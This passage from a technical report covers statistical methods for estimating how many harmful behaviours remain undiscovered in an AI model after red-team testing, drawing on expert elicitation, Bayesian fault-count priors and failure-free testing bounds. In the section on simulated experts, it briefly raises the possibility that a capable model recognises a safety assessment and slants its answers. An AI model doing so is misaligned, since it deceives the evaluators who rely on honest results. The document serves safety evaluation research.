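| Performance-weighted averages | 93% | 45–55% |

A typical expert who claimed to be 90% sure was right about a third of the time. Discussion made eight of the nine experts more accurate, typically by 18 percentage points, but six still failed a statistical test of accuracy. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise seemed to predict who would do well.

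The sample was small because the analysis excluded 11 of the 20 participants, who had looked up or already knew at least one answer. Hemming and colleagues also scored the performance weights on the same questions they had used to set them, which gave the weights an advantage. The case for averaging several people's ranges is therefore stronger than the case for weighting them. A developer with one trusted safety lead would probably do better to ask five people, including some less senior ones.

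### What happened when experts judged AI risk

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used the IDEA protocol to turn benchmark results into a probability of harm. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully with a language model's help. For each of five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, the experts had to assume that it was the hardest one the model could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these exercises. The experts also had a baseline from another study, in which forecasters had put the chance of success without a model at 25%.

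The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. Seven people finished the two-hour workshop, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misreading the question.

Most of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a lot. The other thought that such a model would help only a little, because real attacks are messier than exercises. The groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Each group had settled on its own argument, so a developer who convened only one would have seen much less disagreement.

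The wording of the question was also unclear to some experts, who asked whether the model had to solve the exercise once or every time. One expert lowered their probability for the easiest exercise from 75% to 30% after discussion. A question such as "Is the cipher weakness a real fault?" should therefore state how often an attack has to work.

These experts estimated the probability of one event in a chain that leads to harm, not the number of weaknesses in a model. There appears to be no published elicitation of that number for a frontier model.

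### Language models as simulated experts

Human experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers have started using language models as experts. In a Delphi study, panellists give estimates, see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning, and revise their estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) pairs a human panel with a simulated Delphi study in which the panellists are language models.

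Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared a panel of human experts with a panel of simulated ones on a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, and their answers were closer to those of the more conservative humans. The simulated experts' estimates were also less coherent. The human estimates implied that risk always rises as the AI system becomes able to solve harder tasks, but the simulated ones sometimes implied that it falls.

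In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) checked simulated panels against known answers. They gave five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, the scores of several AI agents on a security benchmark and asked them to predict a withheld score. On three benchmarks, the predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about five percentage points on average. However, the simulated experts' ranges contained the real score only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Like the human experts in Australia, they were better at estimating than at judging their own uncertainty.

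Agreement within a simulated panel is also weak evidence. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after seeing the summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after the summary. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and an analyst who wants a realistic spread should use several models and keep their first answers.

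The simulated panels matched human ones well on probabilities but diverged on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers. This is a more serious problem for a prior on N, which is also a count. It suggests asking a language model for the probability of each named concern, and perhaps for concerns the humans missed, but not for the total.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also worry about what they call epistemic circularity. The simulated experts come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed, so they may share its blind spots. A more capable model might also recognise that it is taking part in a safety assessment and slant its answers. Jackson and colleagues still recommend using simulated experts, but with human oversight.

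### What could calibrate an expert on frontier models

Test questions are useful only if the analyst knows the answers and the experts do not. Hemming and colleagues repeat Cooke's advice to ask at least ten and to make them resemble the real questions. They also found that some experts were confused when they had to give ratios in the test questions but counts in the real ones.

Earlier releases are the obvious source of test questions for the experts. An analyst could give them the documents available just before an older model launched and ask how many distinct faults people reported in its first three months. But well-known jailbreaks make bad test questions because experts remember them. Public incident records also have gaps. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop pointed out that developers publicise successes more readily than failures, and that records often lack detail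 about what the AI system did. The true number of faults in an old model is also unknown, so the experts can only be scored on the faults that somebody found.

Individual concerns are easier to score. A company could ask its experts for concerns about an older model that it still runs, and then have testers try each one directly. If the experts named ten concerns with the same probabilities as in the running example, and those probabilities were right, testers should confirm about seven and would confirm fewer than five only about 3% of the time. A result of four would therefore be a good reason to lower the next set of probabilities. This test would not help with the allowance for unnamed faults. For that, the company needs a record of the faults that its experts did not anticipate.

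Bedford and colleagues cite four conditions for improving judgement: plenty of practice on similar tasks, clear outcomes, feedback on specific answers, and an admission that there is something to learn. AI companies release models often enough to give experts that practice. Clear outcomes depend on using the same definition of a fault from one release to the next.

### Is the prior just a guess?

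One objection is that the prior is a guess and, with so few failures, it determines the answer. The two-fault test supports this objection. With the detection rates estimated earlier, the expected number of faults still hidden is 10 if λ is 12, and 4 if λ is 6. Adding the two already found gives 12 and 6, the totals the experts expected before testing. Forty hours of testing did not change the expected total, because two evenly spaced discoveries give no sign that faults are running out.

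Coolen's reply is to check whether the decision changes between reasonable priors. If the company will release the model with up to five expected faults remaining, λ = 6 supports release and λ = 12 does not. The decision then depends on the prior, so the company needs more testing or better evidence for λ. If the limit is three faults, both priors lead to more testing, so the disagreement does not yet affect the decision.

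Experts also do not have to give a single number. If an expert can say only that the expected number of faults is between 8 and 18, the analyst can calculate the result for all the priors in that range. For the two-fault test, this gives between 6 and 16 faults remaining. That range is wide, but it reflects the expert's uncertainty. Coolen adds that sets of priors can help to show when the experts' judgement conflicts with the data. Conservative Bayesian inference goes further and uses the least favourable prior that fits a few stated beliefs.

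A prior can also be based partly on records instead of opinion. Quigley and Walls, in *Point Process Model for Reliability Analysis of Evolutionary Designs*, treat a new version of a product as the old design plus a set of changes. Records show how the old design performed and how quickly each kind of fault appeared, so the engineers have to judge only how many faults the changes will introduce. In their illustration, the engineers expect 4 vibration faults and 8 manufacturing faults, with a Poisson prior for each. The sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the total has a Poisson prior with mean 12, which happens to match the running example.

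An AI company could do the same for a new memory feature or an extra round of safety training, as long as it discounts evidence from earlier versions. Bedford and colleagues warn that a long record can do harm, because the more data there are on the old system, the more slowly the estimate approaches the right value for the new one. They expect that uncertainty about the effect of a change will often outweigh the value of the old record. Retraining a model is a larger and less predictable change than most revisions to an aircraft part.

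## Updating the prior with a handful of failures

In the running example, experts expect a new chat model to contain 12 faults. Suppose testers spend 100 hours on it and find four. Eight remain if the experts knew there were exactly 12, but if 12 was their average expectation, the right estimate of how many remain could be higher or lower than eight.

### The result for a Poisson prior

Quigley and Walls assume that N, the total number of faults, has a Poisson prior with mean λ. They also assume that testing finds each fault independently with the same probability F, the detected fraction. The probability that testers find exactly j faults and miss exactly r is the probability that there are j + r faults, times the probability that testing finds j of them:

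[exp(−λ) λ^(j+r) / (j+r)!] × [(j+r)! / (j! r!)] F^j (1 − F)^r.

The (j+r)! terms cancel. Splitting exp(−λ) into exp(−λF) and exp(−λ(1 − F)) then gives

[exp(−λF) (λF)^j / j!] × [exp(−λ(1 − F)) (λ(1 − F))^r / r!].

The first bracket is a Poisson distribution for the number found, with mean λF. The second is a Poisson distribution for the number remaining, with mean λ(1 − F), and does not contain j. So if F is known, the number of faults found does not affect the estimate of how many remain.

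Suppose the same testers usually find half the faults in a model in 100 hours, so F = 0.5. Six faults then remain on average, whether the testers found none, four or ten. Only the estimated total changes (6, 10 or 16).

A Poisson prior treats faults as independent, so finding ten of them doesn't raise the expected number that remain, even though it sounds like bad news about the model. Imagine a list of 12,000 possible weaknesses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present. Finding one doesn't change the chance that any other is present. Each weakness that the tests did not find now has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being present, and there are nearly 12,000 of these, so the expected number remaining is still six.

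The formula uses only the value of F at the end of testing, so for a given F it does not matter when the testers found each fault. It also counts only undiscovered faults, so it assumes that the fixes for the four known ones work.

### Letting the results correct the experts

Ten discoveries would make most people doubt the experts' estimate of 12. If the safety training went badly, for example, it probably left many weaknesses at once, and 12 is too low. A Poisson prior with a fixed λ cannot represent this doubt. The usual solution is to give λ its own distribution.

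A gamma distribution with shape a and rate b has mean a/b and variance a/b². If a = 6 and b = 0.5, λ still has a mean of 12, and its standard deviation is 4.9. The prior for N is then a negative binomial distribution, which is wider than a Poisson with the same mean. The negative binomial gives a 68% chance of between 7 and 18 faults, compared with 92% for the Poisson. Its standard deviation is 6, close to the 6.9 that came from averaging the priors of two experts who expected 6 and 18 faults.

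The update is simple. The gamma prior is proportional to λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ), and the probability of finding j faults is proportional to λ^j exp(−Fλ). Their product is another gamma distribution, with shape a + j and rate b + F. Its mean is (a + j)/(b + F), and a fraction 1 − F of the faults remains undetected, so

expected number remaining = (a + j)(1 − F) / (b + F).

With F = 0.5, each fault that testers find raises the estimate of remaining faults by 0.5. The formula gives 3 remaining faults if testers found none, 5 if they found four, and 8 if they found ten.

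The direction of this effect depends on the prior. The table compares four priors, each with a mean of 12, at F = 0.5. The second prior treats the experts' ten named concerns as independent and adds a Poisson-distributed number of unnamed faults with mean five. In that row, the faults found are either the first four concerns on the experts' list or all ten.

| Prior | Remaining if none found | If four found | If ten found |
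|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 12 faults | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Ten independent concerns plus unnamed faults | 8.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Poisson | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Poisson with a gamma distribution for λ | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Under the first two priors, the total is fairly certain, so each discovery leaves fewer faults to find, while under the last, each discovery also suggests that the total is larger than expected. After four discoveries, the last three priors give similar estimates, but after ten, their estimates range from 2.5 to 8. The gamma version seems the most sensible for a new AI model, because the model's faults probably share causes and nobody has a reliable count from similar models.

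Other researchers also favour the negative binomial. *Bayesian inspection model with the negative binomial prior* (Chun and Sumichrast, 2007) proposes three conditions that a prior for the number of defects in a product should meet. Of the distributions it reviews, only the negative binomial meets all three. *Bayesian Inference for Fault Based Software Reliability Models Given Software Metrics Data* (Rodríguez Bernal and Wiper, 2002) uses a Poisson prior but suggests the negative binomial as an alternative, because its variance can exceed its mean.

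The values of a and b also determine how much weight the experts' opinion gets. A prior with a = 6 and b = 0.5 has the same weight as an earlier test that found six faults with a detected fraction of one half. The real test also has F = 0.5, so the two count equally. The experts expected 12 faults, while four discoveries at F = 0.5 suggest a total of eight. The average is ten, and half of that, five, is the estimate of how many remain. If the experts were ten times as confident (a = 60 and b = 5), the estimate would be 5.8 remaining faults after four discoveries and 6.4 after ten, both close to the Poisson answer.

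The formula gives an average, but the distribution around it is wide. After four discoveries, there is about a 95% chance that between one and ten faults remain, and a 2% chance that none do.

### Why the detected fraction matters more than the count

All these figures are based on a known value of F, but nobody observes F directly. If testers found four faults, the estimates from the gamma prior vary widely with F.

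| Detected fraction after 100 hours | Faults testers should expect to find | Chance of finding exactly four | Expected number remaining after finding four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 11% | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12% | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 4% | 0.7 |

The estimate depends more on the strength of the test than on the number of discoveries. It falls from 11.4 with a weak test to 0.7 with a strong one, but rises only from 3 to 8 as discoveries go from none to ten. The count is little help in judging how strong the test was, since four discoveries are about as likely at F = 0.2 as at F = 0.5.

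An analyst who cannot choose between values of F can average over them. Suppose the three values in the table seemed equally likely before testing. Finding four faults changes their probabilities to 40%, 44% and 16%, and the expected number remaining becomes 6.9. There is a 9% chance that no faults remain and a 23% chance that more than ten do. A release decision based only on the expected number would ignore both possibilities. In *Bayesian Extensions to a Basic Model of Software Reliability*, Jewell (1985) added an uncertain failure rate to Jelinski and Moranda's model and found that the mean and the most likely value were both clearly inferior to the full distribution of undiscovered errors.

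An analyst can use a continuous distribution instead of three values. *A sequential Bayesian generalization of the Jelinski–Moranda software reliability model* (Washburn, 2006) combines a negative binomial prior for the number of faults remaining with a gamma distribution for the rate at which testing exposes each fault. The analyst can then update the forecast as testing goes on. But someone still has to choose the gamma distribution, and experts find detection rates hard to judge.

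### Estimating the detection rate from failure times

The timing of the discoveries gives some information about μ, the detection rate. If discoveries become rarer, few faults probably remain, which suggests that μ is high. If they keep coming at the same pace, most of the faults are probably still hidden.

Suppose the four faults appeared after 15, 35, 60 and 90 hours. For any assumed total N, the best-fitting μ is the number of faults found divided by the time spent undetected, summed over all N faults. The four found faults were undetected for 15 + 35 + 60 + 90 = 200 hours in total, and each of the other N − 4 was undetected for the full 100 hours. If N is 6, μ is therefore 4/(200 + 200), or 0.01 per hour.

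| Assumed total | Best-fitting detection rate per hour | Faults remaining | Fit relative to the first row | New faults expected in the next 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.020 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.010 | 2 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 0.004 | 8 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| 24 | 0.0018 | 20 | 0.73 | 3.3 |

Four easy-to-find faults fit the log only slightly better than 24 hard-to-find ones, because the data mostly determine the product Nμ, the rate at which testers find faults at the start. Across the table, N rises sixfold and μ falls by a factor of 11, but Nμ falls only from 0.08 to 0.044 per hour. More testing would help to distinguish between the rows, because their predictions for the next 100 hours differ.

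Quigley and Walls avoid this problem by keeping the experts' λ and estimating only μ. Each of the λ exp(−μt) faults expected to remain then adds the full length of the test to the denominator of the estimate. With λ = 12, the solution is μ = 4/(200 + 807), or about 0.004 per hour. The detected fraction is 0.33, so about eight faults remain. The gamma prior gives nearly the same result, 8.2.

The testers' track record suggested F = 0.5 and six remaining faults under the Poisson prior. The failure times suggest a weaker test and eight remaining faults. With so few discoveries, the difference could easily be due to chance. Quigley and Walls show that when testers have found j faults, the estimated average time to find a fault has a standard error of roughly 1/√j of its value. That is 50% with four faults, and testers would need to find 100 to reduce it to 10%.

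Sometimes the equation has more than one solution. Suppose the four faults appeared after 5, 12, 22 and 38 hours, and none appeared in the last 62 hours. With λ = 12, detection rates of 0.005 and 0.0425 per hour each fit the data better than nearby rates do. The first rate implies that seven faults remain, and the second only 0.2. The data are about four times as likely under the first rate, which is not enough to rule out the second.

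The answer can then depend on the analyst's starting guess. Here, any starting value above about 0.033 per hour leads to the second solution. Quigley and Walls consider two peaks unlikely if there are few faults, the experts are well calibrated and the model's assumptions hold. Two peaks may therefore mean that λ is too high or that some faults are much easier to find than others. A quick plot of how well each value of μ fits would reveal the problem.

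### Four faults in 1,500 hours

Quigley and Walls published a synthetic version of the data from their test of an electronic system. The test revealed four faults in 1,500 hours. The testers also recorded many failures with no identifiable fault, which turned out to come from a problem with the test equipment. Counting those as faults would have made the system look much worse. False alarms from an AI judge could make an AI model look worse in the same way.

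The analysts updated the engineers' prior at each 500-hour review. One of the figures they calculated was the probability of finding at least one more fault in a given amount of further testing. If λ(1 − F) faults remain on average and further testing would find each with probability G, this probability is

1 − exp(−λ(1 − F)G).

The central estimate for the next 1,000 hours was satisfactory, but the lower end of its 95% interval was not. This supported the project manager's decision to raise the stress levels, because a test that is too gentle can have a low chance of finding another fault even when many remain. A red team in the same position could bring in testers with different skills instead of repeating the same attacks.

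The same calculation for the chat model, with discoveries after 15, 35, 60 and 90 hours, gives a 93% chance of finding at least one more fault in another 100 hours. The lower end of the interval is 67%.

A 95% interval for μ includes every value that makes the observed times at least about one-seventh as probable as the best-fitting value does. For the chat model, this interval runs from 0.0011 to 0.0133 per hour. The corresponding ranges are 0.10 to 0.73 for F and 3.2 to 10.8 for the number of remaining faults.

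The one-seventh rule comes from theory about large samples, so Quigley and Walls tested it by simulation. They ran 1,000 simulated tests for each of 168 combinations of λ (from 1 to 25), detection rate (from 0.00001 to 1) and number of discoveries (from one to nine), and compared the results with the distribution the theory predicts. At the 1% significance level, 89% of the combinations fitted the prediction. Most of those that did not fit had a single discovery. Of the 132 combinations with at least three discoveries, only one did not fit.

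The intervals therefore seem usable with as few as three discoveries, provided the model is right. The simulated data came from a model in which every fault is equally easy to find. The intervals are also calculated for a fixed λ. If the experts had expected 6 faults instead of 12, the best estimate for the chat model would be 2.4 remaining faults, below the interval of 3.2 to 10.8. An analyst should report an interval for each reasonable prior, or use the gamma version and allow for uncertainty in both λ and μ.

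### When some faults are harder to find than others

Software faults are usually not equally easy to detect. A fault that affects one request in ten will probably show up on the first day of testing, while one that needs an unusual combination of circumstances may stay hidden for years. Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, argued that the faults which contribute most to a program's failure rate tend to appear first, so testers fix them first. Early fixes therefore improve reliability more than later ones.

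An equal-rate model tends to be too optimistic when some faults are harder to find than others. Discoveries slow down as testers find the easy faults. In the model, discoveries slow down only when few faults remain, so it underestimates the number of hard ones.

Littlewood and Sofer found this bias in all the data sets they analysed. Jelinski and Moranda's model overestimated the programs' later reliability, and so did Littlewood and Sofer's Bayesian version, though by less. They also found indirect evidence for the cause. If the true failure rate follows a curve that flattens out, the straight line of an equal-rate model should start lower and become less steep as more data come in. This happened in every data set they examined. In the published version of the paper, they concluded that both models should be used "only with great caution".

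Suppose the chat model has six easy faults, each with a 90% chance of being found in 100 hours of testing, and six hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, testers will find 5.4 easy faults and 0.6 hard ones, leaving six faults, of which 5.4 are hard to find.

The average detected fraction is 0.5, so λ(1 − F) also gives six remaining faults. The formula works for unequal faults as long as F is the true average. Problems arise when an analyst estimates F from the data or uses it to predict the results of more testing.

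On average, testers will find 4.4 of the 12 faults in the first 50 hours and 1.6 in the next 50. An equal-rate model fitted to those two numbers gives a total of 6.9 faults, so it estimates that 0.9 remain when six actually do. The experts' prior prevents most of this error. If the analyst keeps λ at 12 and estimates only μ, typical failure times give an estimate of 5.3 remaining faults. But this correction depends on the prior being accurate, and the experts may also underestimate the number of hard faults.

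Even an accurate estimate at 100 hours becomes too optimistic if the analyst projects it forward at an equal rate.

| Hours of testing | Remaining if all 12 faults are equally easy to find | Remaining if six are easy and six are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

A company that uses the equal-rate model and wants fewer than two remaining faults would plan for 300 hours of testing. It would still have more than four faults after that testing, almost all of them hard to find.

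Real faults are unlikely to fall into two groups, so Littlewood's model draws each fault's detection rate from a gamma distribution. The longer a fault stays hidden, the harder it probably is to find, so its expected rate falls as testing continues. For example, if the distribution has shape 1 and rate parameter 100, detection rates average 0.01 per hour. After 100 hours, half the faults will remain, and their average detection rate will have fallen to 0.005 per hour. After 300 hours, 3 of the original 12 faults will remain, twice as many as in the equal-rate column.

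The choice of model can matter a lot. In *Inference and prediction for a general order statistic model*, Raftery (1986) fitted two models to three sets of software failures, an equal-rate model and one in which faults become harder to find as debugging proceeds.

| Software failures recorded | Estimate with equal rates | Estimate with harder faults later | Which model the data favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
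| 136 | About 6.5 faults remaining | About 41 faults remaining | Harder faults later, by about 5,000 to 1 |
| 107 | 95% chance that none remain | 27% chance that none remain | Harder faults later, by about 200 million to 1 |

The equal-rate model had already failed a direct test on the set of 107 failures. After the first 99, it gave less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of eight or more still to come, and eight more came. The other model gave an 18% chance.

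Raftery's third data set had only 31 failures and favoured the equal-rate model by just 2.5 to 1, which is too little evidence to establish whether the rates were equal. An AI test that finds four faults has far less data and cannot show whether the faults are equally easy to find, so the analyst has to choose a model on other grounds.

A simulation by Rodríguez Bernal and Wiper shows that five failures can provide little information. The simulated program began with nine equally detectable faults, so four remained after the five failures. The equal-rate model estimated that 4.4 remained, with a standard deviation of 3.7, and Littlewood's model estimated 6.2, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The data slightly favoured the equal-rate model, which was the true one, but not by enough to matter. Littlewood's model predicted less frequent failures than the equal-rate model, even though it estimated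 more remaining faults, because under that model those faults would rarely cause a failure. A larger number of remaining harmful behaviours therefore does not always mean a higher rate of harm.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) provides direct evidence that some flaws are harder than others for AI systems to find. It tested whether ten AI models could rediscover known vulnerabilities in real software. All ten found 21 of the vulnerabilities, and none found 11 others. If each model had an independent 50% chance of finding any given vulnerability, the chance of all ten finding the same vulnerability would be only about one in a thousand. Nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C programs. Individual models found 71–100% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript but only 16–62% of those in C. These are flaws in code, not harmful behaviours, but red-teaming could easily have similar gaps, for example in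 languages that few testers speak. Adding more testers with the same weakness would do little to close those gaps.

Repeated failures give some information about how much detection rates vary between faults. *A Bayesian Analysis of Beta Testing* (Wiper and Wilson, 2003) models trials in which many users try a program and the developer makes repairs only at the end, so one fault can cause many reports. In the invented log of 40 harmful outputs, the ten families of prompts probably have unequal detection rates. But the log contains no direct information about faults that never appeared. Wiper and Wilson point out that maximum likelihood therefore sets the number of faults equal to the number already identified. They instead put a prior on the total number and assume that the rates of seen and unseen faults come from the same distribution.

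*Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* (Dey and Chakraborty, 2022) defines a bug's size as the number of inputs that will reach it during the program's lifetime. If each of those inputs has a chance r of revealing the bug, a bug of size S has a detection probability of 1 − (1 − r)^S. The paper recommends stopping testing when the total size of the remaining bugs is small enough, regardless of how many remain. The method performed satisfactorily in simulations with 200 bugs and at least 1,000 inputs in each phase of testing, but four discoveries would be too few to support such a detailed model.

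With so few data, it is probably best to build the difference into the prior. The experts could divide their 12 expected faults into those the planned tests should find easily and those the tests might well miss. For six easy faults at F = 0.9 and six hard ones at F = 0.1, the Poisson formula gives 0.6 easy and 5.4 hard faults remaining. If the experts cannot say how hard the second group is to find, the analyst can repeat the calculation for that group with F = 0, which leaves all six, and with F = 0.3, which leaves 4.2.

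## What to conclude when testing finds nothing

Suppose 100 hours of testing reveal no faults in the chat model that experts expected to have 12. This result is hard to interpret because it could mean either that the model is safe or that the test is weak.

When testing finds no faults, Quigley and Walls' equation gives a detection rate of zero, which would mean that all 12 faults remain. An analyst could instead rely on the testers' track record of finding half the faults in 100 hours. The Poisson prior then implies that six faults remain, but it also implies that the test had only a 1 in 400 chance of finding none. Either the model has fewer faults than the experts expected or the test is weaker than the testers believe.

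If nobody knows how strong the test was, a clean record mostly favours the explanation that the test was weak. Suppose detected fractions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 seem equally likely beforehand, and λ has the gamma distribution used earlier. After a clean test, the probability that the fraction is 0.2 rises from a third to 88%. The expected number of remaining faults is 6.4, only slightly lower than the 6.9 from the same calculation after four discoveries.

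If testing finds no failures, we can put a likely upper limit on how often the model fails under test, however many faults it has. Most of the theory of failure-free testing concerns that rate.

### The rule of three

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a failure-free test implies for safety-critical software. They assume that failures occur at random at a constant rate of h per hour, so the probability of t hours without a failure is exp(−ht). A flat prior treats every value of h as equally plausible, so the posterior density of h is proportional to exp(−ht). Multiplying by t makes the total probability one, which gives t exp(−ht).

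The probability that h is greater than some value x is therefore exp(−xt). Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

x = ln(20) / t ≈ 3/t.

After 100 hours of testing with no failures, there is a 95% chance that the model fails less than once every 33 hours of testing. After 1,000 such hours, the limit is once every 333 hours. The rule of three from classical statistics gives practically the same limits.

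After t hours of testing without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is t/(t + s), found by averaging exp(−hs) over the posterior for the failure rate h. The chance of another t hours without a failure is therefore only one half. It is 91% for a further period one-tenth as long as the test and 9% for one ten times as long. Civil aircraft are required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Testers with no other evidence would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, before the chance of a billion more reached even 50%.

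If a test of t hours produces x failures and nobody changes the system, the chance of a further s hours without failure is (t/(t + s)) raised to the power x + 1. A single failure during the test lowers the chance that the next t hours will be failure-free from one half to one quarter, and raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/t to 4.7/t.

The flat prior is unlikely to match anyone's beliefs, since it gives a rate of 1,000 failures per hour the same weight as one per 1,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic" and check whether a more informative prior would help. They ask what someone would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure. One prior that leads to this conclusion already puts the chance at 46% before any testing, so nearly all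 the confidence comes from the prior and the test adds only four percentage points.

The limit also holds only if the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses a share m of failures at random, the limit becomes 3/((1 − m)t). The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of 48 successful attacks in the comparison of judges described earlier, and a miss rate that high would raise the limit to 5.3/t.

A program can have many faults and still fail rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of execution. A program with a thousand such faults would have an 82% chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure.

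### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experts usually have some knowledge that a flat prior would ignore, but not enough to specify a complete distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only part of a prior, and the analyst uses the distribution consistent with that part that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, introduced the method with the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software in its main protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the safety case could rely more on a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted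 the software on that basis, but it was never clear how confident they were, or needed to be, in the new figure. Later testing supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a protection system fails at most once in 10,000 demands and can say nothing more. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 10% chance that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then just over 10%. To claim a chance of 1 in 1,000 this way, the expert would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the failure rate is even lower. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving" until there is extensive evidence of failure-free operation.

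Clean testing makes the worst case less extreme. Suppose the experts on an AI model are 90% sure that testers will trigger a severe failure at most once every 10,000 hours, and the company wants to claim a rate of at most one every 1,000 hours. A theorem in Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, identifies the worst distribution for this claim. It puts 90% of the probability on exactly one failure every 10,000 hours and 10% just above one every 1,000 hours. A rate just above the limit breaks the claim but is the least likely to show up in testing. After t clean hours, the confidence in the claim is

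0.9 exp(−0.0001t) / [0.9 exp(−0.0001t) + 0.1 exp(−0.001t)].

This comes to 95.7% after 1,000 clean hours.

The company might also want to know the chance of a failure in the next 100 hours of testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst distribution for that question. The 90% stays where it was, but the other 10% moves to the rate that makes a failure in those 100 hours most likely, given a clean record so far. Before testing, that rate means immediate failure. After 100 clean hours it is one failure every 137 hours, and after 1,000 it is one every 917 hours. The rate falls because testing would probably have exposed a much higher one.

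| Clean hours | Confidence in at most one failure per 1,000 hours: worst case | The same with a flat prior | Chance of a failure in the next 100 hours: worst case | The same with a flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | – | 10.9% | – |
| 100 | 90.8% | 10% | 3.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 63% | 1.4% | 9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Strigini (2023) gives the intuition for the fourth column. As a system keeps running without failure, it cannot be very bad even if it is in the "unlucky 10%".

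The worst case looks better than the flat prior for the first 1,000 hours because it relies on the experts' 90%, a strong opinion that the method doesn't check. In the Australian aircraft study, a typical expert's 90% ranges contained the truth only 36% of the time. If the experts' statement about the AI model deserved 36% confidence instead of 90%, the worst-case confidence after 1,000 clean hours would be 58%. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong a safety assessment can be.

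A developer could try to justify the 90% from its record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all n earlier products met their target, and nothing else is known, the next one will meet its target with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Four successes give 83%, and it takes eight to reach 90%. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

The facilitator should also ask the experts about a stricter target than the one the company needs. If the experts are 90% sure only that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours, and the company wants to claim that same figure, no amount of clean testing will raise the worst-case confidence above 90%. This is because the worst distribution puts all the probability at or just above one in 1,000, and no test can tell those two rates apart.

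Salako and Muhammad stress that a distribution chosen to be cautious about one claim may be optimistic about another. The two worst-case columns in the table therefore use different distributions. The calculations also assume that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao find that when tests may be correlated, a long run of tests without a failure can eventually lower confidence.

### How far a clean benchmark can move belief

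In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean benchmark result should change someone's mind about whether a model produces harmful outputs at a certain rate or at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds.

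AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio for a clean result is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77.

Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of the riskier one from 50% to 44%. A model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of completing the benchmark without a failure.

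The same benchmark is much more informative about common harms. If the riskier hypothesis is a failure rate of 1 in 100, a clean result lowers its probability from 50% to 7%. Even one failure in 520 prompts would favour the safer hypothesis, because the riskier one implies about five.

A harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts to test for. Halving the odds takes 138 prompts if the riskier rate is 1 in 100 and 1,386 if it is 1 in 1,000. With a benchmark of 100,000 prompts, Kaur's upper limit on what is feasible, a clean result can halve the odds only if the riskier rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

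Halving the odds may not be enough to justify release. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the hypotheses start out equally likely, release requires a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts for a rate of 1 in 100 and 9,204 for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

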